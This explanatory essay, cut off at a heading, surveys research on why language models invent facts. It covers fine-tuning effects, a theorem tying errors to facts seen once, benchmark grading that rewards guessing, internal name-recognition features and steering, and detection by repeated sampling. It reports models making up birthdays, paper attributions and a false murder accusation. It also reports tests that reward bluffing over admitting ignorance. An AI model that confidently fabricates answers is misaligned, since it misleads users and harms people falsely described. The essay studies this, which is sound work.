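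Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model invent more facts in general. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2024) raised this question. It found that a model hallucinates more as new knowledge makes up a larger share of its fine-tuning data, according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). The latter paper also describes a result from Sun and colleagues (2025) that suggests one mechanism. After a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If LLaMA behaved this way, learning about Andoria could make it more likely to name Copperton as another country's capital.

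These findings bear on noyb's request that OpenAI adjust its model to correct the record about Holmen. One correction would probably do far less damage than thousands of new biographies. But if OpenAI taught the model a single sentence about him, Berglund and colleagues' results suggest that it might help only with questions that follow the same order as the sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that the model would need to see the correction in several wordings.

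The answers that developers put into the fine-tuning data also affect whether a model invents facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also cites Kang and colleagues (2024), a different group from Kang and Choi. They found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the fine-tuning responses to questions that were unfamiliar to it at the time. If those responses were specific names and dates, the model will tend to invent a name or date. If they were "I don't know", it should be more likely to abstain.

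## Birthdays seen once: a proof that base models err, and a proposal to change how models are graded

In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to give the day and month only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model answered July 3, June 15 and January 1.

The experiments with invented people showed how a model can fail to learn or retrieve a fact from its training text. Kalai's group studied facts that the text leaves out. They proved that a well-trained base model will invent answers about such facts, at a rate one can estimate from the text. They also argue that post-training doesn't fix the problem because developers compare models on tests that reward guessing.

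### From writing answers to judging them

To write only true statements, a model has to tell true candidates from false ones, so a model that judges badly should also write badly. Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into an inequality. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it gives every statement a probability. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the model accepts a date if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, and otherwise rejects it. Then

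error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of acceptable answers to a question (two for a birthday, the true date and "I don't know"), and |E| is the number of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's answers above the cut-off and the share of answers in the source text above it.

The model can make a mistake on the test by accepting a false date or rejecting a true one. If it accepts a false date, it gives that date a probability above 1/364 and will sometimes write it. Suppose instead that the true dates it rejects make up 20% of the answers in the source text. A calibrated model must then also put 20% of its probability on answers below the cut-off. Each rejected true date can have a probability of at most 1/364, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false dates.

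A hypothetical town has 1,000 people, whose birthdays are spread evenly over the year. The source text mentions everyone's birthday equally often, but the model trained on a sample that covered only 800 people, whose birthdays it memorised. Users ask about everyone equally often. The table shows three ways of handling the other 200 people, with the average pretraining penalty for each when the true date appears.

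| Answer for the 200 unseen people | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | δ | Average penalty on the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every date gets 1/365 | just under 200 | 0 | 5.9 |
| One arbitrary date gets 90% | just under 200 | 0.18 | 8.2 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.20 | infinite |

In the first row, the model rejects every date for the 200 people, including the true ones. True dates make up half of the test, so it misjudges 10% of the items. The inequality then implies an error rate of at least 19.5% when the model writes dates, and the actual rate is 19.9%.

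Most users would prefer the third model, yet it has the largest δ, because δ measures whether a model reproduces the mix of answers in its source text, and that text gives a date where this model declines to answer. By the ordinary definition, the third model is perfectly calibrated, since every date it gives is correct. So the title of Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is true only if "calibrated" is defined by δ.

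### Estimating the unseen from what appears once

Unlike in the imaginary town, nobody knows how many people the training text from the web leaves out. Kalai and Vempala estimated this with Alan Turing's method, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a text states a birthday ten times: five times for Einstein, three times for Marie Curie, and once each for two chemists. The singleton rate is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of examples, which here is 2/10, or 20%. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it gives a chemist's birthday, the only kind that the other nine statements would then lack. By similar reasoning, the next birthday statement from this source has about a 20% chance of being about somebody new. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks as the sample grows.

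The later theorem by Kalai and colleagues adds questions and abstention. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, which nature picks at random and independently of the other answers. Whatever the training method, a model that learns from N examples then has, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Suppose the singleton rate is 20% and there are 100 million examples. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is about 0.5%, and the third is 145.5 / 10,000, or about 1.5%. The model therefore gives wrong answers at least 18% of the time, minus δ. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8% and the minimum falls to 7.7%, minus δ. With ten thousand, the minimum is below zero, so the theorem no longer rules out a model that makes no errors.

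Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer in its training text. For unseen questions, it declines as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the example with 100 million facts, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

The theorem uses the singletons to estimate how often people absent from the training data come up. The memorising model errs only about those people and gets every singleton right, so the theorem does not claim that models get the singletons wrong. Real models should do worse, because they also miss facts they have seen, as Allen-Zhu and Li's models did after training on only one biography per person.

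A birthday that wasn't in the training text can't have influenced the finished model, so the proof can treat the date as if it were picked at random after training ends. Whichever dates the model accepts or rejects for that person, its judgement on the Is-It-Valid test is then right half the time on average. A better architecture can't change this, because the training text doesn't contain the date.

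A model can avoid some other errors by working through the question. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give an example of both kinds of error in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. When asked what PGGB stands for, Claude Sonnet 4 produced "Pacific Gas and Electric Company" and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". A model could reject the first by checking the letters. The second fits the letters, but no such bureau exists, and checking the answer against the question would not reveal that.

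### Why pretraining makes a model guess

The theorem would matter little if base models had a large δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. Imagine a dial that multiplies all the model's probabilities above the cut-off by a factor s and then rescales everything so that the total is still 1. At s = 1 the model is unchanged. If L(s) is the average pretraining penalty at each setting, then

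δ = | dL/ds | at s = 1

So if δ isn't zero, turning the dial slightly in one direction lowers the penalty, which means training could still improve the model. In the town example, turning the dial down would lower the penalty for the model that assigns 90% to arbitrary dates. The argument assumes that the network can make this adjustment and that training has settled at a minimum.

Zucchet and colleagues' small model didn't behave this way. It grew overconfident about people who weren't in its training data. The town's second model shows that putting 90% on an arbitrary date raises δ, and so lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate, but leaves the model wrong just as often as before. To make fewer errors about unseen people, it has to decline to answer.

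For this reason Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would have a large δ and a very high pretraining penalty, because ordinary text contains answers to many questions to which the program would reply "I don't know". The theorem therefore establishes that errors are inevitable only for base models that fit their training text well, and developers can train an assistant to depart from that text.

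### Experiments on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They first trained very simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on facts about movies. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Under the theorem, a perfectly calibrated model would reach nearly 100% false statements at a singleton rate of 100%. These models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, which allows a lower error rate.

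Miao and Kearns then generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, with seven details each, and sampled from them to get singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. They fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on the samples. The models invented less, and learned faster, when fewer facts appeared only once. The exact relationship varied so much between models that they treated the theorem as a guide and did not check the inequality itself.

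They also made the small T5 model less calibrated on purpose by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. But in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%.

Even the 40% would not help someone asking about a particular person. Miao and Kearns measured it on biographies the model wrote without being given names. When they gave the model a name and asked it to complete a detail, its error rate stayed about the same after the repetition, while ordinary training kept slowly lowering it. Their explanation is that repetition makes the model more likely to produce facts it has learned well. Writing more often about people whose details it has learned reduces its false statements, even if it has learned nothing more about anyone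 else.

The study isn't entirely independent either. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the study's listed reviewers have the same initials and employers as Kalai and Vempala.

### Where real people differ from the theorem

Facts about real people are less arbitrary than the theorem assumes. A chemist's first publication gives a rough idea of when she was born, and her nationality suggests where she studied. But even if such clues narrowed the possible birthdays from 365 to 30, a random guess would still be wrong 29 times out of 30. The guaranteed minimum error rate in the example would drop from 18% to about 11.6%, because the term 2 / |E| grows as the number of wrong answers shrinks.

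The inequality between writing and judging assumes only that true and false statements are hard to tell apart, and does not require independence. The earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala also has a version with weaker assumptions. According to *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that derives further bounds, this version allows some unseen statements to be more likely true than others, up to a fixed factor.

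The theorem fits false accusations much less well than false birthdays, and it can't explain why ChatGPT called Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer. Whether someone has a criminal conviction is a yes-or-no question with one wrong answer, so 2 / |E| equals 2 and the minimum is far below zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with few options, but it depends on how hard the right answer is to recognise, and a model could nearly always be right about private people by assuming they have no conviction.

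The theorem also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several ways, but don't prove it. Allen-Zhu and Li's results with biographies suggest the opposite for people in the training text, since varied wording made the facts much easier to retrieve.

The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect even more errors when it fails, but that depends on whom the user asks about. Someone who asks only about Einstein will see fewer errors than the theorem predicts, while an employer looking up job applicants will probably see many more.

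The theorem also fits biographies poorly, because it counts a response as wrong if it contains any falsehood. A biography with one wrong date therefore counts the same as one with twenty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

Later stages of training do not require a model to match the pretraining text. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others.

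A reward for correct answers could have this effect by itself. Suppose that on a set of questions option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, and the model has no way of telling which. If it chooses A with probability q, it is right with probability

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward is highest when q is 1, whereas the pretraining penalty is lowest when q is 0.6. Training on the reward therefore pushes the model towards choosing A every time, and the informative probability of 60% becomes 100%. The plots can't show whether this happened to GPT-4, since post-training may have changed it in other ways too.

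### Why a test-taker should never say "I don't know"

The loss of calibration would do less harm if post-training taught models to decline when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They prove that declining is never the best choice under this rule, because it always earns 0, while at least one plausible answer has some chance of being right and so earns more than 0 on average.

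On 1,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that guesses will get about three right and make about 997 false statements. The test will still rank it above a model that answers "I don't know" every time, because that model gets none right.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests that prominent leaderboards or developers' reports used in 2025. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. These included GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers dozens of academic fields. The tenth, WildBench, uses AI graders to score replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. A reply that admits not knowing could therefore score lower than one that invents an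 answer.

Some tests do reward declining to answer. In one question from a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked which of them probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that one can't know. HELM, a large collection of tests, includes this test on its safety leaderboard but not on the leaderboard it features first.

AI graders add to the problem because they sometimes mark a long wrong answer as correct, which rewards bluffing.

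### A penalty that depends on the required confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract points for wrong answers and state the rule in each question's instructions. The instructions would name a confidence threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

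c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

This is zero when c equals t, positive when c is higher and negative when c is lower. The table applies the rule to a model that is 60% sure of a birthday.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

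The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, although the instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% sure.

Several Indian entrance exams and American mathematics contests use or have used such penalties, as did earlier versions of the SAT. Researchers have also long used them to study hallucination, but usually without telling the model about them. Kalai and colleagues name Wu and colleagues (2025) as an exception.

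Stating the threshold matters because the best model depends on it. On the revised AA-Omniscience test, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 to Gemini 4 Carbon's 59 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but 2 to Gemini's 44 if each wrong answer loses three points. Developers who don't know the penalty have to guess how cautious to make a model. If the question includes the threshold, one model can answer freely when it is low and decline more often when it is high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers.

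This check doesn't require the model to write out a probability, which can sound absurd. The paper's example is a chatbot saying it is "1/365 certain" of Kalai's birthday. A model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy also isn't necessarily useful. One that always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, but its user would be better off without the answers.

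AA-Omniscience already deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. But it is a separate test of knowledge and hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues don't think adding such tests is enough. They want established tests such as SWE-bench to adopt stated thresholds, because a model that admits it doesn't know will otherwise keep scoring worse on most of the tests developers advertise.

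### How much do the tests explain?

The proof about grading shows which strategy earns the most points, but it can't show that developers train their models to follow it. The SimpleQA results for o4-mini fit the theory, since it hardly ever declined to answer and scored slightly higher on accuracy than a newer model that declined more often. But OpenAI released the newer model anyway, so developers evidently can resist the pressure from leaderboards. Three of the four people who wrote the preprint work at OpenAI, and a developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training without waiting for public tests to change.

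Models also guess for other reasons. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that a model trained on confident answers to unfamiliar questions will imitate them, regardless of how leaderboards score answers. Human raters may also prefer an answer to a refusal. Kalai and colleagues make a good case that grading contributes to the problem, but they report no experiment comparing its effect with the effects of these other causes.

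KnowRL, one of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues retested, comes closest to such an experiment. Subtracting 1 from each of its rewards gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −2 for a wrong answer, which is the proposed rule with a threshold of two thirds. Refusals rose sharply after this training, which suggests that rewards can change how often a model declines to answer, though other parts of the training may have contributed.

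The model also gave fewer correct answers, which points to a weakness in the proposal. The penalty produces useful answers only if the model can tell a question it is 90% likely to get right from one on which it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can do this well enough to adjust their answers to a stated threshold.

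## How a model recognises a name it knows, and what happens when it misjudges

In several models, researchers have found that internal activity differs after familiar and unfamiliar names, which could help a model distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. By changing that activity, researchers have made models decline questions about a basketball star and invent details about a player who doesn't exist. But a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants, so a model that answers whenever a name is familiar will sometimes make the fact up.

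### How researchers find and change a feature

At each layer, a model represents each token, together with information from the text before it, as a long list of numbers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers. A feature is a pattern across this list, also called a direction, that tends to appear when the text involves a particular concept, such as basketball. To find features, researchers often train a second network to rebuild the lists by combining a few patterns at a time from a very large dictionary. They then read the passages where a pattern is strongest and label it. A label such as "unknown name" is therefore the researchers' description of when a feature is active, and it may be rough.

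A feature may accompany a refusal without causing it, so researchers also intervene. If x is the list of numbers at some token and d is the feature's direction, they replace x with

x′ = x + αd

and let the model continue. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. In a model with only two numbers, adding the direction (0, 1) with α = 4 would turn (3, 1) into (3, 5). Researchers call this steering. If the answer changes as the label predicts, and equally large changes in random directions don't have the same effect, the feature can probably influence the answer.

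### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replaced some of its components. They diagrammed which features strengthened or weakened others as the copy produced a token, then tested the diagrams by intervening in the original model.

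Haiku completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball when the prompt had no chat formatting. The sentence needed a sport to complete it, and the model supplied one, much as it would supply a birth year for the obscure chemist. When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and replied that it had no definitive record of him.

In the chat, features related to sport pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, but what Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features active in any conversation between a user and an assistant directly strengthened the "can't answer" features, which suggests that the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further, and these too seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared.

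Haiku answers only when something suppresses that default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features connected with Jordan activated others labelled "known answer" and "known entity". These weakened the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

This arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, Haiku declined to answer.

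None of the "known answer" features was active in the Batson prompt. In the Karpathy prompt, several of the features found with Michael Jordan were active, though more weakly, and suppressed the features that lead to a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it couldn't recall a paper of his. Once it was going to answer, a famous paper on deep learning was a plausible guess.

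The table lists what happened when they changed the features.

| Name in the question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" features | Haiku invents an answer |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" features | Haiku sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" |
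| Michael Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Not enough to make Haiku decline |
| Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" and "known entity" features | Haiku eventually declines |

The fourth result doesn't fit the simple account. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from the successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows one way false attributions can arise, but not how often they arise that way.

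### Players, films, cities and songs

In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used many more names. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested what Gemma 2 2B and 9B could recall about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got every detail wrong, and discarded the rest. They repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

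The researchers scored each feature by taking the share of known names on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown names. They looked for features that scored well on all four types of name, so a feature that only detected famous basketball players would not qualify. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

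Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, the model declined some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined nearly all of them, for every type of name. The same change also made it decline a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The model normally declined that question. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

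The researchers found these features in the base model, which Google had not yet trained to decline questions. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing form of name recognition to refusals. This agrees with the account of Haiku, although a different company developed that model.

Steering may also affect recall. Some components of Gemma carry details from the name to the point where the answer begins, and they draw more on known names than on unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature on a known name, these components drew less on that name. A steered model might decline a question about a famous person partly because it can no longer retrieve the answer.

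### Do models rely on these features?

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model with changes about twice as large as its existing activity. Their result shows that the features can force a refusal, but changes that large may work in ways that never occur in normal use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same two features in Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the original effect: steering raised refusals on 400 questions about unknown names from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-name feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high value that still occurs on ordinary prompts raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it far beyond the ordinary range raised them by 12 points.

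Che and Li also paired 148 questions about unknown names with similar questions about known ones. The model declined the questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. The researchers then copied the unknown-name feature's value from each question about an unknown name into its partner. This closed 12% of the gap, whereas it would have closed all of it if the feature alone caused the difference. Copying in the opposite direction closed 7%. Copying the known-name feature's value in the same two directions closed 5% and 20%, respectively. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

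Single features may be too narrow a target. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference in activity between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its ordinary values into questions about known names closed 89% of the gap, so this signal can produce refusals without being pushed to extreme values. Removing it from questions about unknown names closed only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model compensated. In Gemma the pattern was reversed, at 27% and 61%. Recognition seems to affect whether these models decline, but the two published features explain little of that effect.

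A model can also have a clear internal signal that something is unfamiliar and still invent an answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Gemma 2 2B. The classifier separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, from questions about real ones without error. In a related test, the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Steering the model's activity along the average difference between the two groups even made it decline to answer less often.

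The strongest support from a newer model comes from Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026). He steered Google's Gemma-4-12B on questions about Polish athletes, with 42 names in each group. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Random pushes of the same strength produced garbled text. But he, too, used strong interventions, applied them at every token, and tested them on the same athletes he had used to calculate the direction. As he acknowledges, the experiment doesn't show that the model's own recognition of a name leads to its refusals.

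### People between famous and unknown

These studies suggest why a half-familiar name could be especially risky. Whether a model answers depends partly on whether it recognises the name, but whether the answer is right depends on a particular fact. The chance of a false answer is

P(false answer) = P(model answers) × P(answer is wrong, if it answers)

The table uses invented figures for three people. The last column assumes the error rate stays the same on the extra questions a model answers if it never declines.

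| Person | Model answers | Wrong when it answers | False answers per 100 questions | False answers if it never declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film star | 99% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Half-familiar chemist | 80% | 50% | 40 | 50 |
| Unknown private person | 10% | 90% | 9 | 90 |

If a model usually declines questions about unknown people, most of its inventions will concern people who are neither well known nor unknown to it. Even then, an answer about the private person is less trustworthy than one about the chemist, because nine in ten of the answers the model does give about the private person are wrong. The explanation is therefore compatible with Min and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's biographies of the least known people had the lowest precision, a measure that excludes declined prompts.

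There is reasonable evidence that recognition and factual knowledge are separate. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka examined Bielik, a family of Polish models. A measure of internal activity separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, but was much worse at predicting whether an answer would be correct. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that could predict wrong answers among the questions a model did not decline, and the best one they found in an older Gemma model had an AUROC of only 0.73.

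Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar separation between declining and knowing in Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Pushing the model away from refusals turned most of them into false answers but left its correct answers intact. Pushing it towards refusals changed how its false answers began, but only about a third became real refusals. In the rest, the model still gave an answer.

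The false dissertation titles that three chatbots gave for Adam Kalai look like the Karpathy case. The models had probably been trained on enough text about Kalai to associate him with machine learning and well-known universities, but not enough to learn the title of his thesis, though nobody has examined their internal activity. The explanation fits Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case poorly, because a private person's name should not have suppressed the model's tendency to decline.

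Direct evidence that errors peak in the middle is weak. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the in-between names, and Lindsey and colleagues describe only one such error. Brzezinka's newer study does cover the middle. It sorts 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities into ten groups by how often people read their Wikipedia pages. On a sample of these, Bielik-11B answered 6% of questions correctly in the least-read group and 68% in the most-read group. It never declined to answer, so its errors were most common for the most obscure names, as in the last column of the table. The largest Qwen3 and PLLuM models he tested never declined either.

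Gemma-4-12B did decline questions, so it offers a better test. The AI judge counted about 88% of its refusals as correct, and with those included, its score hardly changed with popularity. This suggests that false answers were about equally common in all ten groups, with no peak in the middle. But even in the most-read group, only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, so the sample may include few people this model knows well. The peak therefore remains a plausible prediction for models that reliably decline questions about people they don't know.

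Refusals depend on more than familiarity. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. Brzezinka attributes this to a general caution about biographies. Qwen3-1.7B declined none of Kazei's 153 questions on obscure older facts and got about two thirds of them wrong, including who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. All 147 of its refusals were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events named a year. Apparently it declined because the dates were recent, not because it lacked the knowledge.

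None of these studies examined a leading model from 2026. Haiku dates from 2024, and the open models are much smaller than the systems most people use. Brzezinka and Kazei also turned off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped it detect that it lacked the fact. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on current commercial models because steering requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely provide.

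## Asking the same question many times: detecting invention by disagreement

Invented details tend to vary from one answer to the next. When Kalai's group repeatedly asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, for example, it gave different dates. Several detection methods look for this variation by asking a chatbot the same question many times, which requires no access to its internal activity.

### Comparing one biography with twenty others

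Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, most of them people. They chose subjects with long articles to avoid very obscure ones, but annotators still found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences.

GPT-3 then wrote 20 more passages about each subject at a higher temperature. In the most accurate version of SelfCheckGPT, ChatGPT judges whether each of these passages supports a given sentence from the original. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score. If 15 of the 20 passages don't support a sentence about a chemist's doctorate, it scores 0.75. Another version needs less computation because it replaces ChatGPT with a small model trained to detect contradictions. A third looks for the rarest word in the sentence, because a name that appears in only one of the passages is probably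 invented.

The first two columns of figures below give the area under the precision–recall curve, in percent. For false sentences, this is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are false, as the detector flags more sentences. Chance performance equals the share of such sentences in the data, so these figures can't be compared with AUROC. The last column gives the correlation between the detector's scores for whole passages and the annotators' scores.

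| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Small contradiction model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |
| ChatGPT as judge, with Wikipedia's opening paragraph instead of samples | 93.6 | 73.1 | 0.86 |

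All three versions in the table did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities. Checking against the real Wikipedia paragraph worked better still, so repeated sampling is most useful when no reliable source is available. SelfCheckGPT did less well on a harder task, in which Manakul and colleagues left out passages that GPT-3 had entirely invented and looked only for entirely wrong sentences in the rest. The best version scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for chance.

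### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2024, turns disagreement into a single number in three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a language model judges that each implies the other. "Lyon" and "She was born in Lyon" form one group when the question is where she was born. "Lyon" and "France" do not, because being born in France doesn't imply being born in Lyon.
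3. Compute the entropy of the groups. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = − Σ p_c ln p_c

Suppose five of ten answers give the chemist's birthplace as Lyon, three as Geneva and two as Turin. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy when natural logarithms are used). Ten different cities would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten paraphrases of "Lyon" form a single group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0. Calculating entropy from exact wordings would count those paraphrases as ten different answers.

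This version needs only the text of the answers. The full version also uses their token probabilities, but the two performed about equally well.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and test, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings had an AUROC of 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity had 0.687. In another method, the model is given its own sampled answers and classifies the main one as true or false. This method had an AUROC of 0.698 and improved with model size.

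Some of the method's errors come from how it groups answers. Llama 2 sometimes dated the launch of a British television service to 1998 and sometimes to October 1, 1998, and the method treated these answers as different and wrongly flagged them. Dates of birth can cause the same problem.

### Turning a biography into questions

Regenerating a biography sentence by sentence doesn't work well, because the next sentence may describe the person's family in one sample and their profession in another. The samples then differ even if the model can state both facts correctly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into claims and had GPT-4 write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered every question three times. For each question, the researchers added the original claim to the three answers and calculated the entropy of the four. They then averaged the entropy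 over the six questions.

For the claim that the chemist was born in Lyon, one question might be "Where was she born?" If the new answers are Lyon, Geneva and Turin, Lyon has two of the four votes, counting the original claim, and the entropy is about 1.04. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the method assigns the highest possible uncertainty.

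Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each was likely to be true, and better than having it judge each claim after reading its own sampled answers. Judging after reading the samples became slightly more accurate than semantic entropy once each method had discarded the fifth of the claims it ranked lowest, but such a small difference means little with only 21 people. The main source of error was the questions used to test the claims, which sometimes missed a claim's obvious point.

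### How much checking costs

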